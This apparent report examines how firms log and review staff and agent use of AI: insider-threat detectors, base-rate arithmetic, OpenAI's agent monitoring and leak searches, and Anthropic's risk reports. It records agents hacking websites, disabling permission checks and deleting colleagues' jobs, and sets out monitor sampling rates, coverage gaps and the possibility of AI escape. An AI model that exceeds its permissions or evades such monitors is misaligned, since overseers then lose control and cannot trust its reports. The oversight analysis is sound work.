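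The test does not show how well the system would work in a company. Alghamdi and colleagues ran it on 9,571 groups of entries, 46% of them malicious, all from the records of the 99 malicious employees. They included none of the other 1,901 employees, so the test could not measure how often the system would flag an innocent employee. They note that their precision, the share of flags that are correct, reflects this mix and not the rate in the full data. The logs also contain no prompts, so the results do not show how well a model would judge what staff type into an AI assistant.

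Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined detectors that learn what normal activity looks like. The detector reads a day of an employee's activity as text and scores how badly it predicts each piece from what came before:

score = average of −log p(next piece of text | everything before it)

A high score means that the model rated the day's text as unlikely. The text also includes a profile of the employee, with their place in the organisation and simulated personality traits. Angdembay compared the scores of each insider's misuse days with those of the same person's ordinary days. A misuse day scored higher 68% of the time when the score counted the whole text, and 85% of the time when it counted only the part about behaviour. Guessing would give 50%. So part of the original score reflected who the employee was instead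 of what they did that day. Counting only behaviour did not completely remove the profile's influence, because the model still read the profile first. When Angdembay swapped in another person's profile, the model rated the same actions as less likely.

An investigator will want to know why the model flagged someone. Researchers try to find out by identifying patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse. They remove these patterns and compare the change in the score with that from a control, a similar edit that leaves the patterns in place. Angdembay found that the result depends heavily on how the researcher defines "similar". In 33 of 34 runs across seven language models, shifting the measure of similarity by at most 18% of the distance between the two standard measures, in the least favourable direction, removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random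 shifts of the same size left the effect largely intact.

The patterns were a poor sign of misuse. In one data set, the five patterns the method picked were active on only 14 of 73 misuse days set aside for testing, and those 14 days came from two people. In another, removing the chosen patterns worsened the model's predictions no more on misuse days than on ordinary days. Such an explanation could easily persuade a manager that the software had detected dishonesty when it had detected something else about two people. An investigator is better off checking the recorded actions, such as which files left and where they went. Copilot's summaries in Purview, which Angdembay did not test, consist mostly of such actions.

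### Why most flagged people are innocent

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people, because malicious insiders are so rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and one malicious insider. Its detector has an 80% chance of catching a malicious insider and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 50 of the 4,999 innocent people. The chance that any one flagged person is the insider is:

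0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 49.99) ≈ 1.6%

The same detector would look excellent on CERT's data, where 99 of 2,000 employees, almost 5%, are malicious. In a company of 5,000 with that share, it would flag about 198 guilty people and 48 innocent ones, so about 81% of its flags would be correct. The improvement comes entirely from the number of malicious employees the researchers put into the simulation.

A second signal can help a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first, so that innocent people who trip one are no more likely than other innocent people to trip the other. The table shows the results if the second signal is as accurate as the first and the company investigates only people flagged by both.

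| Signals | Innocent people flagged | Chance of catching the insider | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 50 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Both, independent | 0.5 | 64% | 56% |
| Both, where the second also flags half of the innocent people flagged by the first | 25 | 64% | 2.5% |

In the last row, the second signal adds almost nothing. Many pairs of signals in a system like Purview are probably closer to that row than to the one above it. An engineer with a deadline pastes more code into an AI assistant, downloads more files and works later, all for the same harmless reason. Adding extra points for unusually high activity counts the same busy day again. A leaving date from the personnel department is closer to an independent signal, because people don't resign as a result of using AI. But someone about to leave may have honest reasons to copy files, such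 as handing over a project.

Requiring both signals also lowers the chance of catching the insider, from 80% to 64% in the table. A company can avoid that loss by using the second signal only to decide whom to look at first.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector runs. If the 1% is a monthly rate and the detector flags different people each month, the company will wrongly flag about 600 people a year, or 12% of its staff. That may be tolerable if the first check is mild, such as whether the files belonged to the person's own project, but it is much harder to defend if each flag leads an investigator to read months of someone's prompts. In Germany, co-determination law gives the works council a say over such a system.

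### Who keeps the log

In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep business customers' data from its strongest models for 30 days. It introduced the rule with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Many regulated companies had previously used zero data retention, under which Anthropic discards each prompt and answer after analysing them.

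Anthropic argued that it could no longer protect its models that way. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so no single conversation reveals it. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without comparing an account's traffic over time. The argument is sound, since an intruder using an employee's password looks normal in any one session. But the rule meant that prompts from banks and hospitals would stay on a supplier's servers for a month, although Anthropic said it would not train on the data without permission.

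The objections came especially from firms bound by rules on who may see certain material, such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers could not lawfully see some of it. On 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the activity data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. The software sends its findings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them.

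The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Each part of Anthropic's scheme is optional. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, who can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the scheme reaches them. Anthropic therefore temporarily gave up the monitoring over time that it had called necessary in June.

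The customer gains control of the records and takes on the work of reviewing them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says a security chief now has the alert queue "to staff". Serious misuse is rare among a bank's employees too, so the base-rate problem remains and most flags will probably be false alarms. The bank's own reviewers are better placed to clear them, because they can find out whether a suspicious request about hacking came from the team that tests the bank's defences.

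These alerts do little about leaks, because the software does not check for employees pasting company secrets into an approved tool. But the stored data can serve as a log of staff prompts. The customer sets the retention period, so prompts that Anthropic would have deleted after 30 days may now stay with the employer for years. An employer that wants to use this log to investigate staff should tell them and keep that use separate from the safety reviews that justified the storage.

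The move also ends Anthropic's outside review of flagged activity, which a customer's IT administrator could not suppress. With the data in the customer's cloud, an administrator with enough access might delete both the records and the alert about them, much as the Akhters deleted event logs at Opexus. A customer can guard against this by sending alerts to someone outside the IT department and by using storage that blocks deletions until a set date, which the large cloud providers sell.

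## OpenAI: records of staff coding agents and the search for leakers

AI developers can record every prompt that staff send to the company's own models. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (April 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues that they should log all internal use of their strongest models, analyse the logs for signs that an AI is scheming against the people it works for, and follow up on worrying patterns.

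Adler worries mainly about the AI rather than the staff, so the essay argues for monitoring even at a company that fully trusts its employees. AI companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. Adler compares an AI company to a laboratory that handles pathogens, because a model that helps write the security code around it might be able to escape through a flaw in that code. A carmaker, by contrast, can drive a faulty prototype around its own site without endangering anyone outside. After reviewing what companies had made public, Adler concluded that they left most internal use unmonitored, and advised outsiders to assume this unless a company said otherwise.

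Adler asks companies, at a minimum, to review logs after the event. As models improve, companies would probably need controls that can intervene while an AI is still working.

Adler expects some companies to be reluctant to monitor everything, and says they could still take useful steps in the meantime. Having a second model read every session costs money, although probably not much compared with what OpenAI's researchers already spend on AI. Researchers may also dislike a permanent record of their half-formed ideas. The most serious objection is that a complete log gathers a company's research secrets in one place, so a thief who got into it would need little else. That is a reason to guard the log closely and delete old entries, but without a log a company can't check what its models have done. Three regulatory frameworks now also require developers of the most capable models to plan for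 and report on the risks of using them internally, which is hard to do without records.

### What OpenAI records about its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that does much of what Adler had asked for. One of OpenAI's models reviews staff sessions with coding agents, reading the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. It had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. People read only the sessions that the model escalates, so most sessions are never read by a person. This protects staff privacy fairly well, provided that nobody opens the stored sessions for another reason.

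The missing 0.1% is small but not trivial. If there were 20 million sessions in total and the share applied evenly, 20,000 would have gone unreviewed. Random gaps of that size would hardly matter, but if the gap came from a particular tool or setting, an insider who knew about it could use that tool or setting to avoid review.

The 99.9% is also a share of coding traffic only. It excludes ordinary questions to ChatGPT and anything an employee types into another company's assistant on a personal laptop, so OpenAI's coverage of all staff AI use must be lower.

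Thirty minutes is much shorter than the weeks the Department of Homeland Security took to review its acting cyber chief's uploads, but it would still be too long to stop sabotage like the deletions at Opexus.

### Why a record of the agent is also a record of the employee

OpenAI built the review to monitor the agent, and Anthropic used equivalent records for the same purpose in its risk reports. But every session starts with a person's request, so the logs of the agent's actions also show what that person asked it to do.

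Suppose an engineer who is about to join a rival asks a coding agent to find every file on a cheaper way of training models and write a two-page summary. A reviewer checking whether the agent acted against its user's wishes would find nothing wrong, because the agent did what the engineer asked. A check for breaches of security rules might catch the request, but only if the engineer had no right to open the files, so the theft could easily pass review at the time.

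If OpenAI later came to suspect the engineer, an investigator could look up the sessions and find the request, the files the agent read and the summary it produced. Microsoft Purview's basic audit record would show only the files. The agent's written reasoning often includes a guess at what the user wants, which few workplace logs contain. An investigator should treat that guess with care, because someone reading it months later could mistake it for a confession.

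There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used these sessions to investigate an employee. Whether it may do so depends on its internal rules, which will also affect how employees view the log.

### The search for press leaks

OpenAI reportedly uses AI to look for employees who talk to journalists. In February 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff have a custom version of ChatGPT with access to Slack (the company's workplace chat service), email and documents. When a news article about internal matters appears, they give the text to this ChatGPT. It looks for files and channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

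The story has a single source, a person familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's account includes no confirmation from OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers have publicly presented an internal agent that answers data questions in ordinary language and draws on Slack messages and documents. The Decoder suggests that this agent could be used to find leakers. The presentation shows that OpenAI has the technology, but not that its security team uses it this way. OpenAI has also advertised for investigators to detect insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. It isn't known whether the search has ever identified a leaker.

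A search like this has one advantage over the alerts in Purview, because it begins with a leak that has certainly happened. Suppose a company has 4,000 staff and an article contains two secrets. One is in a document that 400 people can open, and the other is in a Slack channel with 300 members. If access to one had nothing to do with access to the other, about 30 people would have both:

4,000 × 10% × 7.5% = 30

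If the leaker is among the 30 people on the list, each has on average a 1 in 30 chance of being the source, or about 3%. That is about twice the 1.6% in the earlier example of a detector that watches all staff, but 29 of the people on the list are still innocent. The real list would probably be longer, and could easily include 200 people, since those who can open the document tend to work with people in the channel.

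The list may also omit the leaker, who could have heard both secrets in conversation without opening either file. Journalists often rely on several people, and if one employee supplied the first secret and another the second, a search for people with access to both could exclude the two who talked. The list's usefulness also depends on whether the tool shows who could open a file or who actually did. The Decoder describes a tool that shows who could, while the headline of Palazzolo's story mentions access logs, which usually record who did. Records of who opened a file give a shorter list and fairer grounds for questioning an employee.

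The search covers messages as well as access records, so it intrudes on people who have nothing to do with the leak. If a journalist writes about a subject that employees discussed in a Slack channel, the search may show their conversation to the security team.

### Who may see which projects

A company that shares a secret with fewer people has fewer suspects if it leaks. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the opening of a July 2025 Financial Times story, cites several people close to OpenAI who said the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. The changes began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

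One of them was "information tenting", under which employees can see only the projects they have clearance for. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes how, while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with other cleared colleagues. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless it had specifically approved a connection to the internet, to make it harder to send model weights out.

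Tenting works against both careless and malicious insiders, because neither can reveal what they never learned. However, City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the approach. There is no published estimate of the lost output, and it would be hard to show that a project slowed because two researchers never had a particular conversation.

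OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Tenting does little to prevent distillation, since anyone with a customer account can collect answers. Tenting protects unreleased research, which a competitor can't get by asking ChatGPT.

AI assistants complicate tenting. An agent that could search every document in the company would let an employee in one tent read the contents of another, so the agent must be limited to its user's own permissions. But the ChatGPT that the security team uses to search for leakers has to look across the tents to find a secret wherever it is stored. If the report is accurate, that account is among the most sensitive at OpenAI, and the few people who can use it need closer monitoring than almost anyone they might investigate.

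### Rules on rivals' assistants

None of these records cover an employee who uses a competitor's tool through a personal account. The question of using a rival's tool comes up often at an AI company, because a rival's coding agent may be better than the company's own.

Google has had the clearest rule. In June 2025 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, told software engineers to use only internal AI models for coding and to get approval before using outside tools for other work, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Telecom Live's *Google tells software engineers that they need permission to…*. The restriction was still in place in April 2026, when most employees could not use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns but could ask for exceptions, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up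 On AI Coding*.

Some staff at Google DeepMind did get Claude for coding. Other engineers resented this, particularly because Google was pressing employees to use AI and considering their use of it in performance reviews. One proposal was to equalize access by removing Claude for everyone. Several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave over it (Shopifreaks, *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding*, 2026). They would still have had Gemini, so the threat is a sign of how much some researchers value a particular tool.

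Meta restricted rival tools for a different reason. It worried that text written by Claude or Codex could reach its training data, and that it might then distil a competitor's model by accident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing systems. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) reports strict limits on engineers in Meta's applied AI division, which was building the company's own coding tools. According to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*, the rules barred engineers from using AI output to create test tasks or analyse code, and Meta temporarily halted some work. A memo warned of serious disputes with partner companies. Meta said it has clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

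Logging would help Meta more than a block would. To show that its training data is clean, the company needs to know which code an outside model wrote, and it can learn that only from session records.

OpenAI has not published a rule on its staff's use of competitors' assistants. Some employees used Claude Code until Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in August 2025. The LessWrong essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* says Anthropic did so because OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code in the run-up to GPT-5's launch, while the newsletter The State of AI says the dispute was about benchmarking, or testing models against one another.

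xAI has no rule of its own on record either. Its developers used Claude through the code editor Cursor until January 2026, when Anthropic cut them off. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* reports that xAI co-founder Tony Wu told the team, "We will get a hit on productivity", but said the loss would push xAI to build its own coding tools. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, citing The Information, reports that engineers then kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. If so, Anthropic's block had the same effect as Samsung's ban, because the work continued and xAI's code went to a competitor through an intermediary and accounts that xAI did not control.

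In July 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba told employees to stop using Claude Code for work and switch to its own coding platform, Qoder, according to one person cited by Reuters in People Matters' *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Claude Code*. Developers had found that Claude Code checked users' time zones and proxy settings and put subtle markers into the prompts it sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee said this was an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation the month before, so that dispute may have contributed to the order, along with security concerns.

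ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, chose a narrower rule. 凤凰网's *字节跳动限制员工用个人账号通过Claude、Codex等外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026) reports that since November 2026 the company has blocked outside AI tools from all code repositories and internal documents classed as L4, so employees can't open them with Claude or Codex accounts they bought themselves. Hong Dingkun, a ByteDance manager, told staff that a leak of material at level L3 or above would have very serious consequences. When some asked whether the real aim was to push them towards ByteDance's own AI products, Hong replied that banning the alternatives is a poor way to promote a product. The report comes from a social media account that covers large technology companies, so some details may be inaccurate. The rule is sensible because it restricts particular files, as SK Hynix does with its chip research, and lets staff use whatever tool they like on less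 sensitive work.

Google's staff could reasonably ask the same question as ByteDance's staff. A company that sells an AI assistant benefits commercially when its own engineers use it, and security is a respectable reason to give for requiring them to.

### Leaks and safety concerns

Employees at AI companies sometimes know about dangers that the public does not, and some of them will want to tell someone. How this affects the case for logging became a practical question at OpenAI around the start of October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into OpenAI's own agents hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

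OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they acted within the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to draw on outside safety experts. They deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also say they coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outside parties.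 Wang had told an executive about accidentally clicking on a sensitive email.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right. It didn't say in its statements which records the investigators used, so the case is no evidence that OpenAI searched prompt logs or used the special ChatGPT.

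It does affect how staff will regard such records. Someone worried that a safety test was misreported might open documents from other projects, ask a coding agent to compare two versions of the results, save a copy and talk to an outside expert. Someone selling secrets might do the same. The two cases differ in who received the information and why, but the logs often don't show that, so they would look much alike.

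An employee who knows this may stop asking. Engadget quotes Wang warning colleagues that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI denies that this is its policy, and it may be right. But staff act on what they believe, and when a company keeps the details of a dismissal private, they have to guess which conduct caused it. The researchers, who have an interest in saying so, describe former colleagues as afraid to speak. OpenAI's current employees have said little in public, which could reflect fear, agreement or ordinary discretion.

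Research on other workplaces suggests that some staff will avoid being logged. Ravid, who led a meta-analysis of studies on monitoring, told Scientific American that workers are creative at finding "ways to reassert their freedom". The safety review would miss any session that staff moved to a personal account or a model at home. Adler's proposal depends on logs of all internal use, so a company that uses the logs to hunt for leakers may weaken its checks on its own models.

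Companies still need to be able to investigate employees, because a well-meaning researcher who gives confidential files to an outside group can expose their secrets as surely as a careless one. Looking for the source of a published leak is also less intrusive than scoring every employee all the time, as long as the company searches only after a leak.

OpenAI could keep the two uses apart. The team that reviews agent sessions could hold the log, and leak investigators could get particular sessions only if someone outside the security department approved. That person would record each request. Staff would need to know this rule in advance. OpenAI could also exclude messages to its board, regulators, lawyers and approved outside assessors from the leak search, since a person with a genuine concern would most likely use those routes.

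OpenAI recently updated its whistleblower policy, The Information reports. Until 2024, departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticise the company or else lose equity they had already earned. US law separately protects some reports of wrongdoing. But an employee deciding whether to write to the board will also want to know whether the security team's ChatGPT can read the message. Published accounts describe the tool as having access to email and give no assurance that it can't read such messages.

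## Anthropic: what its risk reports say is and is not logged

Anthropic has published more about what its monitoring misses than OpenAI, whose one main published figure is that its system covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to the danger of its models, commits it to a public risk report every three to six months. The first was the *Risk Report* (2026) for February. The August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic cut some passages from the public versions, in some cases because they would help people get round its defences.

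Both reports deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as Claude tampering with safety research or helping someone build a biological weapon, and give much less space to dishonest employees. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a companion document on Claude Opus 4.6, leaves out threats in which deliberate harm by people is central. Most of what Anthropic has disclosed about insiders is therefore in its appendices and accounts of things that went wrong.

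### Logging is not the same as reviewing

Anthropic can store a session without any person or software ever reviewing it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a statement from the August document that Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of automatic review but logs most of that traffic. Stored sessions can still be useful later. thezvi mentions one test in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

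In February, the first check on Claude Code was the employee using it. Claude Code usually asks for approval before it runs a command that the employee has not already allowed. Anthropic conceded that this check is weak because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking closely. Most employees also let Claude Code change code and run simple commands without asking.

A second model then reviewed a sample. For more than 90% of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 examined at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. Each time, it also read the earlier steps of the session, so it saw more than 10% of all actions. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions and each has an independent 10% chance of selection. The reviewer sees the first action if it selects any of the 20, which has a probability of:

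1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The sampling includes the last action only 10% of the time. Sampling like this works well against slow misconduct, such as collecting files over a long session, but poorly against a single harmful command at the end of a session.

The reviewer flagged about 10,000 items a week. A cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the reviewer caught 91% of 187 invented sessions containing subtle attacks, between 98% and 100% of two smaller sets made by outsiders, and all five real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack. But Anthropic tested only the reviewer, so these figures don't show how many attacks Sonnet 4.5 would then have discarded as false alarms. The tests also covered agents that misbehave, not employees who ask an agent to do something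 wrong.

By August Anthropic had two monitors, which covered most internal users. The rates below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report by the security blog ai.rud.is, and match the passage thezvi quotes.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, from the most common agent tools | Claude's output only | All |
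| Other answers with written reasoning, where Claude appears to use tools | Claude's output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions in the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic where Claude appears to use tools | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads anything the first one flags. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the text passing through agent tools reaches the second monitor.

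The monitor with the fullest coverage does not read what the employee typed, which makes it less useful for building a case against a person, because the person's request is the most important evidence. Claude's reasoning often restates the request, which partly makes up for this. The design is sensible for detecting a misbehaving AI, since the best evidence there is the AI's own reasoning. The monitors look for signs that Claude has deceived its user, sabotaged its task, weakened Anthropic's security or tried to hide from observation. As with OpenAI's review, an agent that faithfully helped a thief could pass most of these checks.

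A second stage sorts the flags, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. thezvi reports that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the real attacks in two of Anthropic's tests. Requiring two signals before investigating an employee involves the same trade-off.

### Who the review leaves out

Fewer than 10% of employees had opted out of the February review. Anthropic gave the example of staff who use Claude Code on customers' data, which needs privacy protections that the monitoring could not yet provide. This is a good reason, but it leaves some people who handle especially sensitive material outside the review, a weakness that CISA's exception for its acting head shared.

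Anthropic stated in August that its monitoring misses some agent use in ways that a sufficiently alert AI could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch it off, which the public report doesn't describe. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic has fixed some of the new ones. An employee with technical access might already know these weaknesses, whereas an AI model would have to work them out.

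*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that Anthropic has since expanded the automatic review to most other internal use of its strongest models as agents. It is unknown how much of this use the review still doesn't cover. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, but these may not stop someone who deliberately tries to get round them.

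Two other checks are more useful against people. One is an automatic review of proposed changes to Anthropic's main code base. It compares a change's stated purpose with its actual effects, so it could expose a back door whether a person or an agent wrote it. The other is the security team's monitoring of servers and staff laptops, which Anthropic describes as aimed mainly at outside attackers and malicious insiders. This monitoring is the system most likely to catch an employee who steals, but the February report gives no coverage or detection figures for it.

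### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

Anthropic's largest known gap involved contractors. AI developers pay them to converse with models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. From May 2025, Anthropic released some of its models with classifiers, programs that read conversations and block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

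The cause was a flag that turned off the blocking. Anthropic had created it for internal use, and someone had applied it to the contractors' platforms. The flag also stopped the system from recording which conversations the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic still had the transcripts, but the worrying ones were not marked, and no reviewer received an alert. A failure that also disables alerts can last a long time, because reviewers receive no alerts when nothing is wrong either.

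Outside vendors had screened the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", a category that covers individuals and small groups with limited resources in its February report. Anthropic thought that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. The great majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating answers prepared for them.

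Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports how Anthropic found the gap. The company received an outside tip in the same month, but it concerned a separate incident on the same platforms.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers from a model so that the developer can fix the problem. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of the conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

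The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable for the 62. The red-teaming transcripts are weaker evidence, because a contractor with bad intentions could most easily have hidden misuse there. If five of those 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one only about 34% of the time. The Next Web does not mention staff reading any of the 757 from Anthropic's own teams, who are insiders too.

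Even so, the review is a good example of how to search a large log without intruding much on the people in it. Software scanned what 50,000 people had typed, and staff then read 92 transcripts. Anthropic could do this only because the flag had not also stopped it from storing transcripts.

In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now judges that the risk at that time was low, a step higher, because the February report had not considered the human feedback platforms. Discovering the failure also led the company to think it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. Anthropic disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same problem.

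The tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password that lets a program use a model directly. They used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and no one took model weights or customer data.

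Unlike the 50,000, these contractors knew they were exceeding their permissions. They were malicious insiders if they meant to steal the model's answers to train a rival, which is thezvi's main worry about the incident. But they may only have wanted a better model for their own use. The response was fast, but an outsider's tip prompted it.

### The employee whose use nobody logged

The August report also describes an accident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic neither logged this employee's use of AI nor covered it with automatic review. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitoring also missed these agents. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which are programs that staff were running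 on the shared machines.

Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent deleted them by mistake while trying to delete only its own, but it can't confirm this without a record. The company has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

Nothing suggests that the employee meant harm. But without a log, Anthropic had to infer what the person had asked for, and a less trusted employee might have come under suspicion for an agent's mistake. A malicious insider could also delete colleagues' work and blame the agent, and the company would struggle to disprove it. A prompt log would probably have cleared the employee in a case like this, though staff usually think of such logs as evidence against them.

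The accident also shows why a single coverage figure can mislead. Suppose a company logs 99% of its staff's AI use, but the missing 1% includes a tenth of the use on its most sensitive machines. The company would have a one in ten chance of having no record of an incident on those machines, ten times what the overall figure implies. Exceptions tend to be more common in sensitive work because it often involves unusual tools and private data. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that its automatic review still did not cover every employee or all use on such clusters, though the expansion announced on 31 August should have narrowed the gap. Coverage on the systems where an insider could do the most damage would be a more useful figure, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published one.

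### Insiders and model weights

Anthropic uses its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stronger protections for its more dangerous models, to prevent theft of model weights by criminals, political hackers, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders are out of scope. A footnote in the February report defines them, regardless of skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request access would therefore count as sophisticated. Anthropic does not say how many people this covers, but the definition could include many of its technical staff.

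The company does have defences that would slow such a person down. The February report lists ten, and several of them would work against an employee:

- A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights.
- Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that hold them.
- People with special privileges on the cloud systems must sign in again every hour.
- Staff devices run only approved software.
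- The network limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas.

Limiting outbound bandwidth works because weights are large. If a model took up two terabytes and the limit were 100 megabits a second, copying it out would take about 44 hours, long enough for someone to notice. The limit would not protect a research method that fits in one paragraph, which could be copied out in less than a second. The two-person rule gives no protection if both employees are in on the theft, or if the second approves requests as casually as staff approve Claude Code's commands.

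The August report keeps the same scope, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls. The company also stated that no leading AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own disclosures therefore show that it does not meet the standard it recommends for every developer.

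The August report briefly addresses sabotage, arguing that there is little risk of anyone deliberately training a model to have harmful aims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, summarises the argument that such a person would have to evade Anthropic's monitoring and also succeed technically, and that few people would want to try because most act out of self-interest. The post's author finds this unsatisfying. thezvi adds that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended.

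The technical part of the argument is stronger than the part about motives. Most people could not hide a fault that would survive months of further training and testing. But insiders sometimes do damage with nothing to gain, as the Akhters did when they deleted 96 databases. The claim that an insider would struggle to evade the monitoring also depends on how much the monitoring covers, and Anthropic describes its coverage as incomplete.

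Anthropic plans to close that gap by the time its models can speed up AI research enough to meet a threshold in its policy. Its goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". These logs would cover much more than the sampled reviews of 2026, and Anthropic has said openly that they will cover staff.

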